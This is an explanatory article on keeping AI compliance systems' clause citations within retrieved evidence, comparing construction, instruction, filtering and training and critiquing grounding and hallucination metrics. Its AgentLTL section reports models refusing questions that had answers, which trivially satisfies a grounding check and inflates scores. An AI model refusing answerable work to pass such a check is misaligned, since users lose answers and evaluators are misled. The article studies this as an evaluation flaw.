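If the operator never entered a consent clause in the database, a search can't return it for a trace to cite. Reference answers that an engine derives from the same database will omit it too. A system could then pass every check while allowing an email that fully identifies its sender and has a working unsubscribe link, even though the recipient never consented.

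An outdated database misleads both the system and the evaluator. For example, the Government of Canada's current text of section 6 of the real Act contains an exception that is missing from the version in force until April 26, 2023. The exception, subsection 7.1, covers certain messages from online undertakings, which are broadly services that stream programs. The recipient must have consented to receive a program at an electronic address, and the message must be part of that program or accompany its transmission to that address. A system with a 2022 copy would still require an unsubscribe link in such a message.

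The version numbers in the log identify the copy of the database, but someone has to compare that copy with the official text to check whether it matches the law. A complaint about an email from 2022 depends on the law at that time, so the newest text is not always the right one. An operator could store the dates on which each clause was in force and have the system select clauses by the date of the message.

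The two stores can also fall out of sync, a risk that Atf and Lewis acknowledge. Suppose a new law requires that readers be able to unsubscribe in two clicks. The operator updates the clause's text in the SQL database but doesn't change the Prolog rule, which tests only whether a link exists. The search finds the new text, the engine applies the old rule, and the system allows an email that takes five clicks to unsubscribe from. A reviewer who looks up CASL-UNSUB-001 will read a requirement that the engine did not apply.

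The shared ID doesn't expose this error, because it is the same in both stores. Atf and Lewis also use hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to detect changes. A hash can show that the text has changed, but not whether the Prolog rule still means the same thing as the text. The search indexes are built from the clause texts, so they can also go out of date and may keep ranking clauses by their old wording.

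The authors plan to run regression tests across both stores, rerunning known cases after a change. The email with the five-click route would be a useful test for the two-click law, because its verdict should change from allow to safe-rewrite.

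## Ways to keep citations inside the retrieved set

Out-of-retrieval citations, which name clauses the system didn't retrieve, are easy to detect. Operators would rather prevent them or correct them before anyone reads the explanation. The four main ways to do this differ greatly in what they guarantee.

| Method | What the operator does | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Makes retrieved IDs the only ones the system can output | No out-of-retrieval citation in the field that holds citations |
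| Instruction | Tells the model to cite only what it retrieved | None |
| Filtering | Runs a program that removes or corrects citations that fail a test | Every citation that reaches the reader has passed the test, if the program runs last |
| Training | Adjusts the model on examples of good citation | None, though violations may become rarer |

With any of these methods, a system can still cite a retrieved clause that is irrelevant to the case or that it didn't use.

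### Construction

A rule engine like ScenarioBench's satisfies the grounding rule automatically if the operator loads only the retrieved clauses into it, because it has no other clause IDs to return. An engine that holds the whole database can apply and cite a clause that the search missed.

A language model needs a restricted output format to keep its citations inside the retrieved set. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. When the model is about to write a clause ID, the software can set to zero the probability of every token that doesn't continue a retrieved ID, then scale up the rest to add up to one.

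Suppose the search for the promotional email returned only CASL-UNSUB-001 and CASL-TRX-EXCEPT-001. The model has written "CASL-" and gives "IDENT" a probability of 0.6, "UNSUB" 0.3 and "TRX" 0.1. The software rules out "IDENT", so the model can no longer cite the identification clause. The probability of "UNSUB" rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and that of "TRX" to 0.25.

This example also shows the main danger of the method, which is that the model can cite a retrieved clause that doesn't support its point. The model was probably about to make a point about the sender's name, and it will now probably cite the unsubscribe clause for it. A program would have caught the out-of-retrieval citation without the restriction, but the restricted trace passes the check, so only someone who reads the clause will notice the mistake. Adding "no retrieved clause applies" to the permitted outputs is a sensible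 precaution, because the model then isn't forced to choose a clause.

In a simpler version, the retrieved clauses are numbered from 1 to 10 and the model cites them by number. Ordinary software then converts each number into a clause ID and rejects any number outside that range. The model never writes an ID, so it can't misspell or invent one.

Either version controls only the citation field. If the model also writes a paragraph of reasons, it can mention "section 11" there from memory. It can also misquote a clause that it cites correctly. The operator can prevent such misquotes by having software copy the clause's text from the database into the explanation.

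### Instruction

The easiest method is to tell the model what it may cite. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested this on questions about computer code. Its framework checks the logs of agents against formal rules. Agents are language models that work in several steps and call tools such as a file reader. The task involves no law, but the requirement resembles the grounding rule because an answer may name only what the agent found during its search.

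The test used 16 open-source Python projects, with ten questions per project about which file defines a particular function or class. Three models could list folder contents and open files. The default prompt already told them to read the code and not to rely on memory. The strict prompt allowed them to name only files and functions they had seen in a file they opened, and told them to reply with a fixed "I don't know" sentence if they couldn't find the answer. Two runs of each combination of question, model and prompt produced 1,917 valid logs.

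Elkoussy and Perez's test for grounding is a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of each run:

*for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ)*

Here *a* is the final answer, *ent(a)* is the set of file paths, function names and other identifiers in it, and *out(τ)* is the set of such identifiers in the tools' output. A separate test counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected names and path. The table gives the percentage of each model's runs in each category.

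| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

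No model was both correct and grounded in more than 4.1% of its runs. The strict prompt raised the share of grounded answers for all three models, but mostly by making the two larger ones refuse. A refusal names no files or functions, so it satisfies the predicate trivially, just as an empty trace satisfies the grounding rule. Under the strict prompt, 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers were refusals, which over about 320 runs means 11 refusals and one correct answer. For Gemma the share was 71.4%, or about 30 of 42.

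A refusal is often better than a wrong guess, and a compliance system can treat it as "escalate". But each of these questions had an answer in the code, so an agent that refused had failed to find it.

With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B also opened about seven more files per run and gave correct answers ten percentage points more often, though almost all of those answers still counted as ungrounded under the predicate.

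#### Whether the predicate is too strict

The low scores are partly due to how the program applies the predicate. The definition covers any tool output, but the program counts only files the agent opened. If an agent lists a folder, sees `api.py` and names it in the answer, the program counts that path as ungrounded, even though the agent retrieved it and didn't invent it. The reason for the stricter rule is that a list of file names doesn't show which file contains a function.

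The program also searches the opened files for the functions and classes they define, so an answer could fail for naming a function that an opened file only uses.

One unsupported name fails the whole answer, so long answers are more likely to fail. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's examples, an agent's answer contained 76 names, of which 53 passed. Even if each name independently had a 99% chance of passing, an answer with 76 names would pass only 0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 47% of the time, while an answer with four names would pass 96% of the time. Both prompts encouraged long answers by asking for a thorough answer that cited specific files, classes and functions.

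A clause trace avoids most of these problems because it contains only a few IDs, which the program checks against an exact list. The 4.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a compliance system would follow an instruction to cite only retrieved clauses. The study is better evidence that instructions don't guarantee compliance and that refusals can inflate a grounding score.

The predicate is also too lenient because an agent can pass by opening the wrong file and naming it as the answer. About half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were incorrect but grounded, and Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of them to this kind of mistake.

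#### Memory or folder names

Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of the correct but ungrounded answers came from the models' memory of well-known code. If so, such answers should be more common for popular projects, but in their detailed results they are less common. Under the default prompt, 51.3% of answers about the least popular projects were correct but ungrounded, compared with 22.9% for the most popular. They also write in the main text that correctness falls as projects become less popular, but in the detailed results it rises from 24.0% for the most popular projects to 52.0% for the least popular.

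Popular projects also tend to be larger, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison can't rule out memory. But in a small project, an agent can often guess the right file from the folder listing. So some of the ungrounded answers may be good guesses from retrieved file names, which the program doesn't count as evidence.

#### Comparison with a model judge

Elkoussy and Perez also used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to check whether the tool log supported every claim in the same answers. They gave it the question, the log and the answer, ran it five times per answer, and took the majority verdict.

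The judge and the predicate agreed on 77.6% of the runs, which is less impressive than it sounds. The predicate passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on

*0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75.4%*

of runs, mostly because both fail most answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

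Elkoussy and Perez's totals don't fit their claim that the judge in effect treats the predicate as necessary but not sufficient. If every answer that passed the judge had also passed the predicate, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of runs. The actual figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, and that roughly another 4% passed the judge but failed the predicate. Folder listings may account for some of these, because the instructions allowed the judge to accept support from any tool result. The judge could also be wrong, and the study did not compare either method with human reviewers.

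### Filtering

A filter checks the model's output with a separate program, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter Bloomberg built for an assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. In a month-long pilot without the filter, 55 users asked roughly 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes cited URLs that weren't among the retrieved documents. It also cited real documents that didn't contain the text it attributed to them, which *EvidenT* calls *citation drift*.

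The filter runs before the model writes the answer. After the search, a language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and labels each with its document's URL. A program then compares each passage with the document at that URL. A second call to the language model writes the answer using only the passages that match, and puts a URL after each sentence.

The comparison uses 5-grams, which are sequences of five consecutive words. If *G₅(p)* is the collection of 5-grams in the passage and *G₅(d)* the collection in the document, then

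*overlap = |G₅(p) ∩ G₅(d)| ÷ |G₅(p)|*

The program treats the passage according to the result:

- If the overlap is above 0.7, it keeps the whole passage.
- If the overlap is above 0 but no more than 0.7, it keeps only the matching part.
- If the overlap is 0, it searches the other retrieved documents. If one has an overlap above 0.7, the program replaces the URL with that document's. Otherwise it drops the passage.

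For example, the invented clause "The address must stay valid for 60 days after the sender sends the message." has 14 words and so ten 5-grams. If the model copies "message" as "email", only the last 5-gram changes, so the overlap is 0.9 and the program keeps the passage with the wrong word in it. If the model copies "60" as "30", five 5-grams change, so the overlap is 0.5 and the program cuts the passage back to the parts that match.

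A longer passage can pass the check with the same error. A clause of 104 words has 100 5-grams, and changing "60" to "30" near the middle affects five of them. The overlap is 0.95, so the program keeps a clause with the wrong deadline. Dropping the word "not" would lower the score no more than that, and a threshold of 0.9 wouldn't catch either error. For statutes and contracts, it is safer to have software fetch the clause's text by its ID than to check a model's copy.

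#### Citation repair

Repair matters because the models often attached the wrong URL to a genuine passage, so a filter that only deleted faulty citations would have discarded many useful passages. Kabra and colleagues report this error, called URL drift, in 24.2% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and 13.5% for Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion). They report no wholly invented passages, though 16.4% of the smaller model's passages and 0.6% of the larger model's were partly unsupported.

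The repair rule could fail on legal texts because their sections share stock phrases. Suppose the model copies a passage from section 11 but labels it section 6, and both sections contain "for the purposes of this section". The overlap with section 6 is small but above zero, so the program doesn't search for the right source. It keeps the stock phrase, cites section 6 for it and discards the rest. Searching all the retrieved clauses whenever the overlap is low would avoid this.

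#### Results on real questions

Kabra and colleagues tested the filter on about 500 questions from the pilot. They compared it with a direct prompt that asked for citations and one that required a citation after every sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers that cited at least one URL that was not retrieved, and the percentage that cited at least one document an expert had chosen as sufficient.

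| Method | Non-retrieved URL, 8B | Non-retrieved URL, 70B | Expert's document, 8B | Expert's document, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 31 | 18 | 52 | 73 |
| Citation after every sentence | 54 | 23 | 47 | 71 |
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 77 | 93 |

Demanding more citations made the problem worse, probably in part because a single bad URL fails an answer and each extra citation adds another chance of one. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer such errors. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

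The 0% is an observed rate, and with no failures in 500 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The model that writes the final answer also writes out the URLs, so it could alter one. Kabra and colleagues describe a last step that formats paragraphs, removes repeated URLs and standardizes company terms, but they don't mention checking the URLs again. Adding a short program to compare the final URLs with the retrieved list would turn the result into a guarantee.

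Kabra and colleagues call the expert-document score "groundedness", but it is a weak test. An answer that cites the expert's document once gets a full score even if it also cites five irrelevant documents. The metric also doesn't test whether the matching document supports the sentence that cites it. And because the experts didn't list every sufficient document, some answers without a match may have cited good sources. The metric does show that the filter didn't achieve its 0% by removing useful citations.

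The filter still loses some material. In the paper's tests with the larger model, a threshold of 0.7 kept 91% of passages and left 0.6% partly unsupported. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced that share to 0.2% but kept only 81% of passages. In a rule-based decision, a lost passage might be the exception that changes the verdict.

Checking and the extra model call added about two seconds to a typical ten-second response. Bloomberg later ran the system for five months with more than 200 users, and positive ratings rose by 28% compared with the earlier assistant. Kabra and colleagues caution that other changes, such as better search or a different interface, could have contributed.

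#### Quoting a clause and applying it

The filtered answers were almost entirely copied. About 98% of their ten-word sequences also appeared in the cited documents, compared with 27% to 33% for answers from the two prompts. Kabra and colleagues designed the system for copied answers and don't recommend it for paraphrase or synthesis.

A rule-based decision needs statements about the facts as well as quotations. For example, "This footer has no unsubscribe link" describes the email and appears in no clause. A filter based on word overlap would delete that sentence or leave it unsupported, even though it connects the clause to the verdict. A compliance system could still use such a filter for its clause quotations, but it would need another test for its statements about the facts.

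### Fixed checks around a model's decision

A filter can also examine a finished decision. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages each policy as a versioned software component that specifies which documents to search, what evidence a decision needs, which outcomes are permitted and when a human must review the case. A language model proposes the decision. An audit step then checks its citations and format without changing the verdict, and an optional controller program can overrule the model.

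One study compared 13 methods on 600 tasks, using the same small Gemma model for every method that needed one. Its "citation precision" is the share of citations that refer to retrieved evidence, so it measures compliance with the grounding rule, not whether the evidence is relevant.

| Method | Citation precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 1.000 | 28.5% |
| Model with ordinary retrieval | 0.994 | 49.8% |
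| Policy component, no audit | 0.990 | 53.3% |
| Policy component with audit | 1.000 | 53.8% |
| Policy component with audit and controller | 1.000 | 61.2% |

Keyword search has perfect citation precision because it can cite only the clauses it retrieves, but it made the fewest correct decisions of the 13 methods. The audit removed the last 1% of bad citations and hardly changed the decisions. For a system that already cites well, checking citations and improving decisions are largely separate tasks.

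Even 53.8% is modest on these tasks, because a system that always answered "needs review" would be right on 272 of the 600 (45.3%).

The controller's results show the risk of letting fixed rules overrule a model everywhere. Of the 401 decisions it changed, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. The net gain of 44 correct decisions came almost entirely from one group of 150 tasks, which asked whether policies conflicted. Every expected answer in that group was "needs review", and the controller got all 150 right. On risk classification, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 47.3%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend fixed rules only where a policy is explicit, such as an outright prohibition or a missing mandatory document.

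These figures come from eleven short policy texts that the researchers describe as synthetic, illustrative or inspired by real ones. One expert set the expected answers. The researchers also studied results on the same 600 tasks while developing the system, so the scores may overstate how well it would do on new cases.

#### What to do when a citation fails

An operator also has to decide what to do when a citation check fails. Deleting the bad citation makes the trace comply, but the verdict may have depended on that clause. If a system returns "block" and cites only a clause it never retrieved, deleting the citation leaves the verdict with no stated grounds. Sending the case to a person is safer. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' design, missing evidence leads to an outcome of "unknown" or "review".

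Another option is to tell the model what went wrong and let it try again. Elkoussy and Perez tested this in a separate experiment, in which seven models did artificial arithmetic tasks under rules about the order and content of tool calls. When the software blocked a forbidden call and explained the problem, average compliance rose for five of the seven models. When it ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than with no enforcement. One of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with warnings and 0.530 with termination.

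However, the warning setting is not a guarantee, because the software lets a blocked call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. A compliance system could instead allow one or two retries and then escalate, so that no explanation citing a clause outside the retrieved set reaches a reader.

### Training

An operator who can retrain the model can teach it to cite without being told to. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 862 examples in which the retrieved documents often disagreed or didn't contain an answer. The model first had to write a judgment on each document and classify how the documents conflicted. It then wrote either an answer with document numbers such as [d3] after its sentences, or a fixed refusal.

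The researchers used three prompts to test each model before and after training, making twelve comparisons on 736 new examples. On average, training raised *citation sufficiency*, the share of supported claims that have a citation attached, by 36.3 percentage points. *Citation precision*, defined here as the share of cited documents that support the claim, changed little on average. It is a much harder test than Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' measure of the same name.

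The trained models therefore cited more often but chose their documents about as accurately as before. A compliance model trained this way might cite a clause for more of its reasons, but it would not necessarily choose clauses more accurately.

The effect of training on grounding depended on the prompt. Mishra and colleagues counted a claim as grounded only if a suitable document supported it and the answer cited that document. With a 40-word prompt, untrained models scored between 0.03 and 0.11 and trained ones between 0.79 and 0.86. But the short prompt didn't describe the citation format, so the untrained models probably lost points mainly because they didn't cite. With a prompt of nearly 2,000 words that explained the whole procedure, the untrained models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. The largest model did slightly better before training (0.851) than after it (0.812).

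Training had a clearer effect on whether models answered at all. The benchmark includes 128 questions that the documents can't answer. The researchers scored refusals with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Untrained models scored at most 0.429 with any prompt, while trained models scored at least 0.826. Trained models also wrongly refused 1% to 12% of answerable questions, depending on the model, the prompt and the source of the questions.

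The written judgments seem to help. When the researchers trained two of the models on the final answers alone, these versions did worse on every measure with the short prompt. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models that learned to write judgments had 3% to 6% more training examples. Their outputs were also about ten times longer, which makes each decision slower and more expensive.

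A trained model can still cite a document it didn't retrieve, so training is best combined with a restricted output format or a final check. The check could in principle also supply the training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that was half a score for following procedural rules. The other half depended on the correct answer and on how closely the model's tool calls matched a reference sequence. The model's accuracy on their arithmetic tasks rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. A reward based on the grounding rule would need similar additions, because a model could otherwise get full reward by citing nothing.

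## Measuring completeness, order and hallucination

An empty trace satisfies the grounding rule, so a system can comply without explaining anything. An evaluator also needs to know which relevant clauses a trace omits and which irrelevant ones it includes. Atf and Lewis define several measures for this in ScenarioBench, most of which compare the system's trace with the hidden reference answers.

### Scoring a trace

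Let *C* be the set of clauses the system cites, *R* the retrieved set and *G* the reference trace. The reference closure, *G⁺*, is the reference trace plus the exceptions and precedence rules that bear on it. *P* is the set of clauses that the reference answers mark as supporting the decision, as violated or as exceptions. Writing *n( )* for the number of clauses in a set, four of the measures are:

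| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | n(C ∩ G) ÷ n(G) | Share of the reference trace that the system cites |
| Correctness | n(C ∩ G) ÷ n(C) | Share of the system's citations that belong to the reference trace |
| Policy coverage | n(P ∩ (C ∪ R)) ÷ n(P) | Share of P that the system cites or retrieves |
| Strict hallucination rate | n(C outside G⁺) ÷ n(C) | Share of the system's citations that lie outside the closure |

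Completeness and correctness are simply recall and precision for traces.

A fifth measure compares the order of the clauses. Atf and Lewis suggest Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of clauses that appears in both traces:

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

Tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The overall trace score, *T*, is the average of completeness, correctness and order.

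The demonstration run on the promotional email cited UNSUB and TRX-EXCEPT. The reference trace lists IDENT, UNSUB and TRX-EXCEPT, so completeness is 2/3. Both citations are in the reference trace, so correctness is 2/2 = 1. The two shared clauses appear in the same order in both traces, so tau is also 1. The overall score is (2/3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.89, and the strict hallucination rate is 0.

The next table compares this trace with three variants. RECORDS is an invented clause about how long a business must keep its files, and it is outside the closure. FAMILY is an invented ID for the exception covering messages between relatives, and the example assumes it is inside the closure.

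| Trace | Completeness | Correctness | Order | Overall | Strict hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSUB, TRX-EXCEPT | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| UNSUB, TRX-EXCEPT, RECORDS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| UNSUB, TRX-EXCEPT, FAMILY | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0 |
| UNSUB, IDENT, TRX-EXCEPT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0 |

The last three traces have the same overall score but very different faults. One cites an irrelevant clause, one cites an exception that a careful reviewer might well want to see, and one cites the right clauses but swaps two of them. The swap is hardly a fault, because the duties to identify the sender and to offer an unsubscribe mechanism are independent and a system can check them in either order. Order matters more when one clause depends on another, as an exception depends on its rule, so a fairer measure would score order only for those pairs.

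Tau is also undefined when the traces share fewer than two clauses, because there are no pairs to compare. A trace that cites only UNSUB has a completeness of 1/3 and a correctness of 1. Its overall score is 0.78 if the evaluator sets order to 1 in such cases, and 0.44 if order is set to 0. Atf and Lewis offer tau only as an example and don't specify which value to use.

An empty trace raises the same problem for the hallucination rate, which becomes 0 ÷ 0. If the evaluator counts this as zero, a system that never cites anything has a perfect rate, so the rate means little without completeness. A system can also lower its rate by citing more clauses from the closure. Adding three more exceptions from the closure to the trace with RECORDS would cut the rate from 1/3 to 1/6, even though the irrelevant clause would still be there. Correctness would fall to 2/6, which is a good reason to report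 it alongside the hallucination rate.

#### The liberal hallucination rate

Atf and Lewis also define a liberal version of the hallucination rate, in which a citation outside the closure counts as neutral if the system retrieved the clause and the clause is consistent with the decision. If the search returned RECORDS and the evaluator judges it consistent with "safe-rewrite", the rate for that trace falls from 1/3 to 0.

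The liberal rate is useful because a reference trace is meant to be minimal. If an email breaks two clauses and either is enough for the verdict, the evaluator may list only one, and the strict rate could then penalize a system for citing the other. But the liberal rate depends on how "consistent" is defined. For the original promotional email, a system might correctly cite a consent clause as violated under the actual Act, although the reference trace contains no consent clause. If the closure omits it too, the strict rate counts the citation as a hallucination. The liberal rate might do the same, since missing consent is a reason to block the email, not to rewrite it.

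#### Clauses cited in the wrong role

Atf and Lewis's definitions of completeness and correctness compare clauses but ignore the roles that the trace gives them, which is a serious gap. In the variant of the promotional email whose only fault is the missing link, a model returned "safe-rewrite" but cited the identification clause as violated and the transactional exception as not applicable. If the reference trace for that variant contains the same three clauses, the model's trace has a completeness of 2/3, a correctness of 1, an order of 1 and a hallucination rate of 0. The demonstration trace, which correctly identified the missing link, has the same scores.

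An evaluator can close much of this gap by counting a clause as a match only if its role also matches. The bad trace then has one match, the transactional exception, so its completeness falls to 1/3 and its correctness to 1/2. The demonstration trace's scores do not change.

Equal weighting is also a problem, because a trace that omits UNSUB loses as much completeness as one that omits IDENT, even though UNSUB is the reason for the verdict and IDENT is a duty the email may well have satisfied.

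### Retrieved clauses and relevant clauses

The grounding rule compares a citation with what the search returned, while the strict hallucination rate compares it with the evaluator's closure. A citation can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

| | Inside the closure | Outside the closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | Passes both tests | Obeys the grounding rule but counts as a hallucination |
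| **Not retrieved** | Breaks the grounding rule but does not count as a hallucination | Fails both tests |

Suppose the search ranks UNSUB eleventh, just outside the top ten, and a language model cites it from memory along with TRX-EXCEPT. The trace breaks the grounding rule, but its hallucination rate is still 0, and its completeness, correctness and order are the same as if the search had found the clause. Policy coverage doesn't reveal the violation either, because it counts any clause that the system cites or retrieves. Detecting the violation requires comparing the cited IDs with the list of retrieved IDs.

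The opposite case is a trace that cites RECORDS after the search has returned it. The citation obeys the grounding rule but counts as a hallucination. Atf and Lewis overlook this case when they conclude that enforcing the grounding rule keeps hallucination at zero. Their conclusion holds only if every clause the search returns lies inside the closure. Their demonstration log meets this condition, since it lists two retrieved clauses and both belong to the reference trace. No grounded trace could therefore have had a hallucination rate above zero in that run.

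They also say the demonstration log flags unretrieved clause IDs as "hallucinations", so the grounding test's results appear under the name of the hallucination test. A reader who sees "hallucination: 0" in such a log has to find out which test produced it.

#### Other meanings of "hallucination rate"

The meaning of "hallucination" is even less settled across the wider literature. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, treats hallucination as a property of the test setup, not of the model alone. The setup includes the input, the output, the unit being judged and the evidence, which may be a supplied source, retrieved material or knowledge of the world at a given date. A correct citation of a real statute that is missing from the database is accurate when judged against world knowledge but unsupported by the retrieved material.

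Two other studies show how far the formulas differ. *BIOGEN* (2025) describes a system that interprets data on gene activity in research on antimicrobial resistance. Its hallucination rate is

*H = 1 − (interpretations with at least one verifiable identifier ÷ all interpretations)*

where an identifier might be the DOI of a published paper. One genuine citation is enough, whatever else the interpretation cites. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which concerns life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects, human reviewers marked each citation as correct and relevant, nonexistent, irrelevant or impossible to access. The "hallucination score" for an answer is the number of correct citations divided by the number of citations given, so a higher score is better.

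The strict rate in ScenarioBench is 1/3 for the trace that cites UNSUB, TRX-EXCEPT and RECORDS. The life-cycle score would be 2/3, and the formula in *BIOGEN* would give 0 if clause IDs counted as verifiable identifiers. The measure that Kabra and colleagues use for copied passages is similarly lenient, since it counts a passage as hallucinated only if no source supports any part of it. Two systems' published hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

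### How retrieval limits completeness

Under the grounding rule, a system can cite a reference clause only if its search found that clause. Every cited reference clause is therefore also a retrieved reference clause, and completeness splits into two factors:

*n(C ∩ G) ÷ n(G) = [n(R ∩ G) ÷ n(G)] × [n(C ∩ G) ÷ n(R ∩ G)]*

In words,

*completeness = (share of reference clauses retrieved) × (share of those that the system cites)*

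If the search retrieves no reference clauses, the second factor is undefined and completeness is 0. Otherwise the second factor is at most 1, so completeness cannot exceed the share of reference clauses that the search retrieves.

Suppose a reference trace has five clauses, the search finds four of them, and the system cites three of those four. Completeness is then 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. Even if the system built its trace perfectly from the retrieved clauses, completeness would be at most 4/5. This limit is one drawback of the grounding rule, since it doesn't apply to a system that is free to cite from memory.

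The split also helps with diagnosis. A completeness of 2/3 on the promotional email can come from either of two faults:

| Fault | Share retrieved | Share of those cited | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses IDENT | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The search finds IDENT but the trace omits it | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Fixing the first fault requires a better search or a larger k, while fixing the second requires changing the component that builds the trace. If an evaluator reports only completeness, the operator can't tell which fault to fix.

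The equation holds for each case, but not necessarily for averages across cases. Suppose the search finds every reference clause in one case and the system cites half of them, while in a second case the search finds half and the system cites all of those. Completeness is 0.5 in both cases. But the average share retrieved and the average share cited are both 0.75, and their product is about 0.56. An evaluator should therefore multiply the two shares for each case before averaging.

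### ScenarioBench's results

Atf and Lewis ran two small tests. The first used hybrid search on all 16 scenarios, with and without one step of "reflection", in which small programs read the log and adjust the system's settings. The second compared keyword search (BM25) with hybrid search on the promotional email alone.

| Test | Accuracy | Completeness | Coverage | Strict hallucination | Time (ms) |
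|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 scenarios, no reflection | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 16 scenarios, one reflection step | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 10.5 |
| One email, keyword search | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 8.2 |
| One email, hybrid search | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 17.6 |

The first two rows show why evaluators should score traces as well as verdicts. Without reflection, the system made every decision correctly but cited on average only 54% of the clauses in the reference trace. Accuracy could not reveal the difference between the two versions because both had a perfect score.

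The perfect accuracy is much weaker evidence about the system. The correct outcome was "escalate" in nine scenarios, "safe-rewrite" in four, "block" in two and "allow" in one, so a program that escalated everything would have been right 56% of the time. The researchers wrote the 16 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real cases. Even if they were, a system with a true error rate of 17% would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. The expected answers also came from a rule engine, which used the same synthetic clauses as the tested system's own rule engine.

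The system also had a perfect macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four outcomes. With so few cases, one error can change this score a lot. If the system had wrongly escalated the single "allow" case, accuracy would have fallen only to 0.94, but macro-F1 would have fallen to 0.74 because the F1 score for "allow" would have been zero.

The zero hallucination rate is little evidence about language models, because a rule engine can't make up a clause from training text as they can. It does show that the traces stayed inside the closure even after reflection lengthened them. But scenarios the developer had never seen would better test whether reflection can select relevant clauses.

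Reflection added about one millisecond in this test, or 11% of the original running time. A reflection step that called a language model would take far longer.

#### Keyword search against hybrid search

On the promotional email, hybrid search took more than twice as long as keyword search and produced the same scores. Atf and Lewis conclude that stronger retrieval alone does not improve explanations. That may be true, but this comparison provides little evidence either way.

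The demonstration used TF-IDF instead of embeddings for the vector half of the hybrid search. TF-IDF is the basic keyword weighting that BM25 refines, so both versions matched words rather than meaning. A fair test would need one search to find more of the reference clauses than the other, so that the evaluator could see whether the trace also improved.

The timings are also hard to generalize because they come from a single email. The hybrid run on that email took 17.6 milliseconds, which is odd because the same table gives an average of 9.5 milliseconds for hybrid runs over 16 scenarios. The two tests may have used different code or hardware. Atf and Lewis set an illustrative time limit of 12 milliseconds, which keyword search meets and hybrid search exceeds, but a difference of nine milliseconds would hardly matter to a compliance department reviewing emails.

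#### A first decision that was wrong

One of the paper's examples is inconsistent with its reported perfect accuracy. In the table that illustrates reflection, the system first decides to block the promotional email. But the paper reports an accuracy of 1.000 without reflection on all 16 scenarios, and in the demonstration run the system also classifies this email correctly without reflection.

The table may show an imagined run or one with other settings, but either way it is an illustration, not a result. It is the paper's only example of reflection correcting a decision. The measurements contain no such correction and support the narrower claim that reflection completed traces for decisions that were already right.

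### Did the search miss the clause?

Atf and Lewis blame the missing IDENT on the component that builds the trace, but their own coverage figures point to the search.

Policy coverage counts the clauses in *P* that the system either cites or retrieves. Under the grounding rule, every cited clause was also retrieved, so coverage is the share of *P* that the search found. For the promotional email, *P* should contain the same three clauses as the reference trace. Completeness and coverage are both 0.667, which means the search found two of the three clauses and the system cited both. If the search had found all three and the trace had omitted one, completeness would still be 0.667, but coverage would be 1.000.

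The demonstration log, which shows two retrieved clauses, is consistent with this. However, Atf and Lewis label the printed output as abridged and may have shortened the list, which weakens the evidence.

One of their predictions also gives their account some support. They predict that a program which adds IDENT to the trace whenever the search has found it will raise both completeness and coverage to 1.0. But their definition of coverage already counts retrieved clauses, so adding one to the trace couldn't raise coverage. The prediction makes sense only if their program computes coverage from the trace alone. In that case the coverage figure just repeats completeness, and the search may have found IDENT after all.

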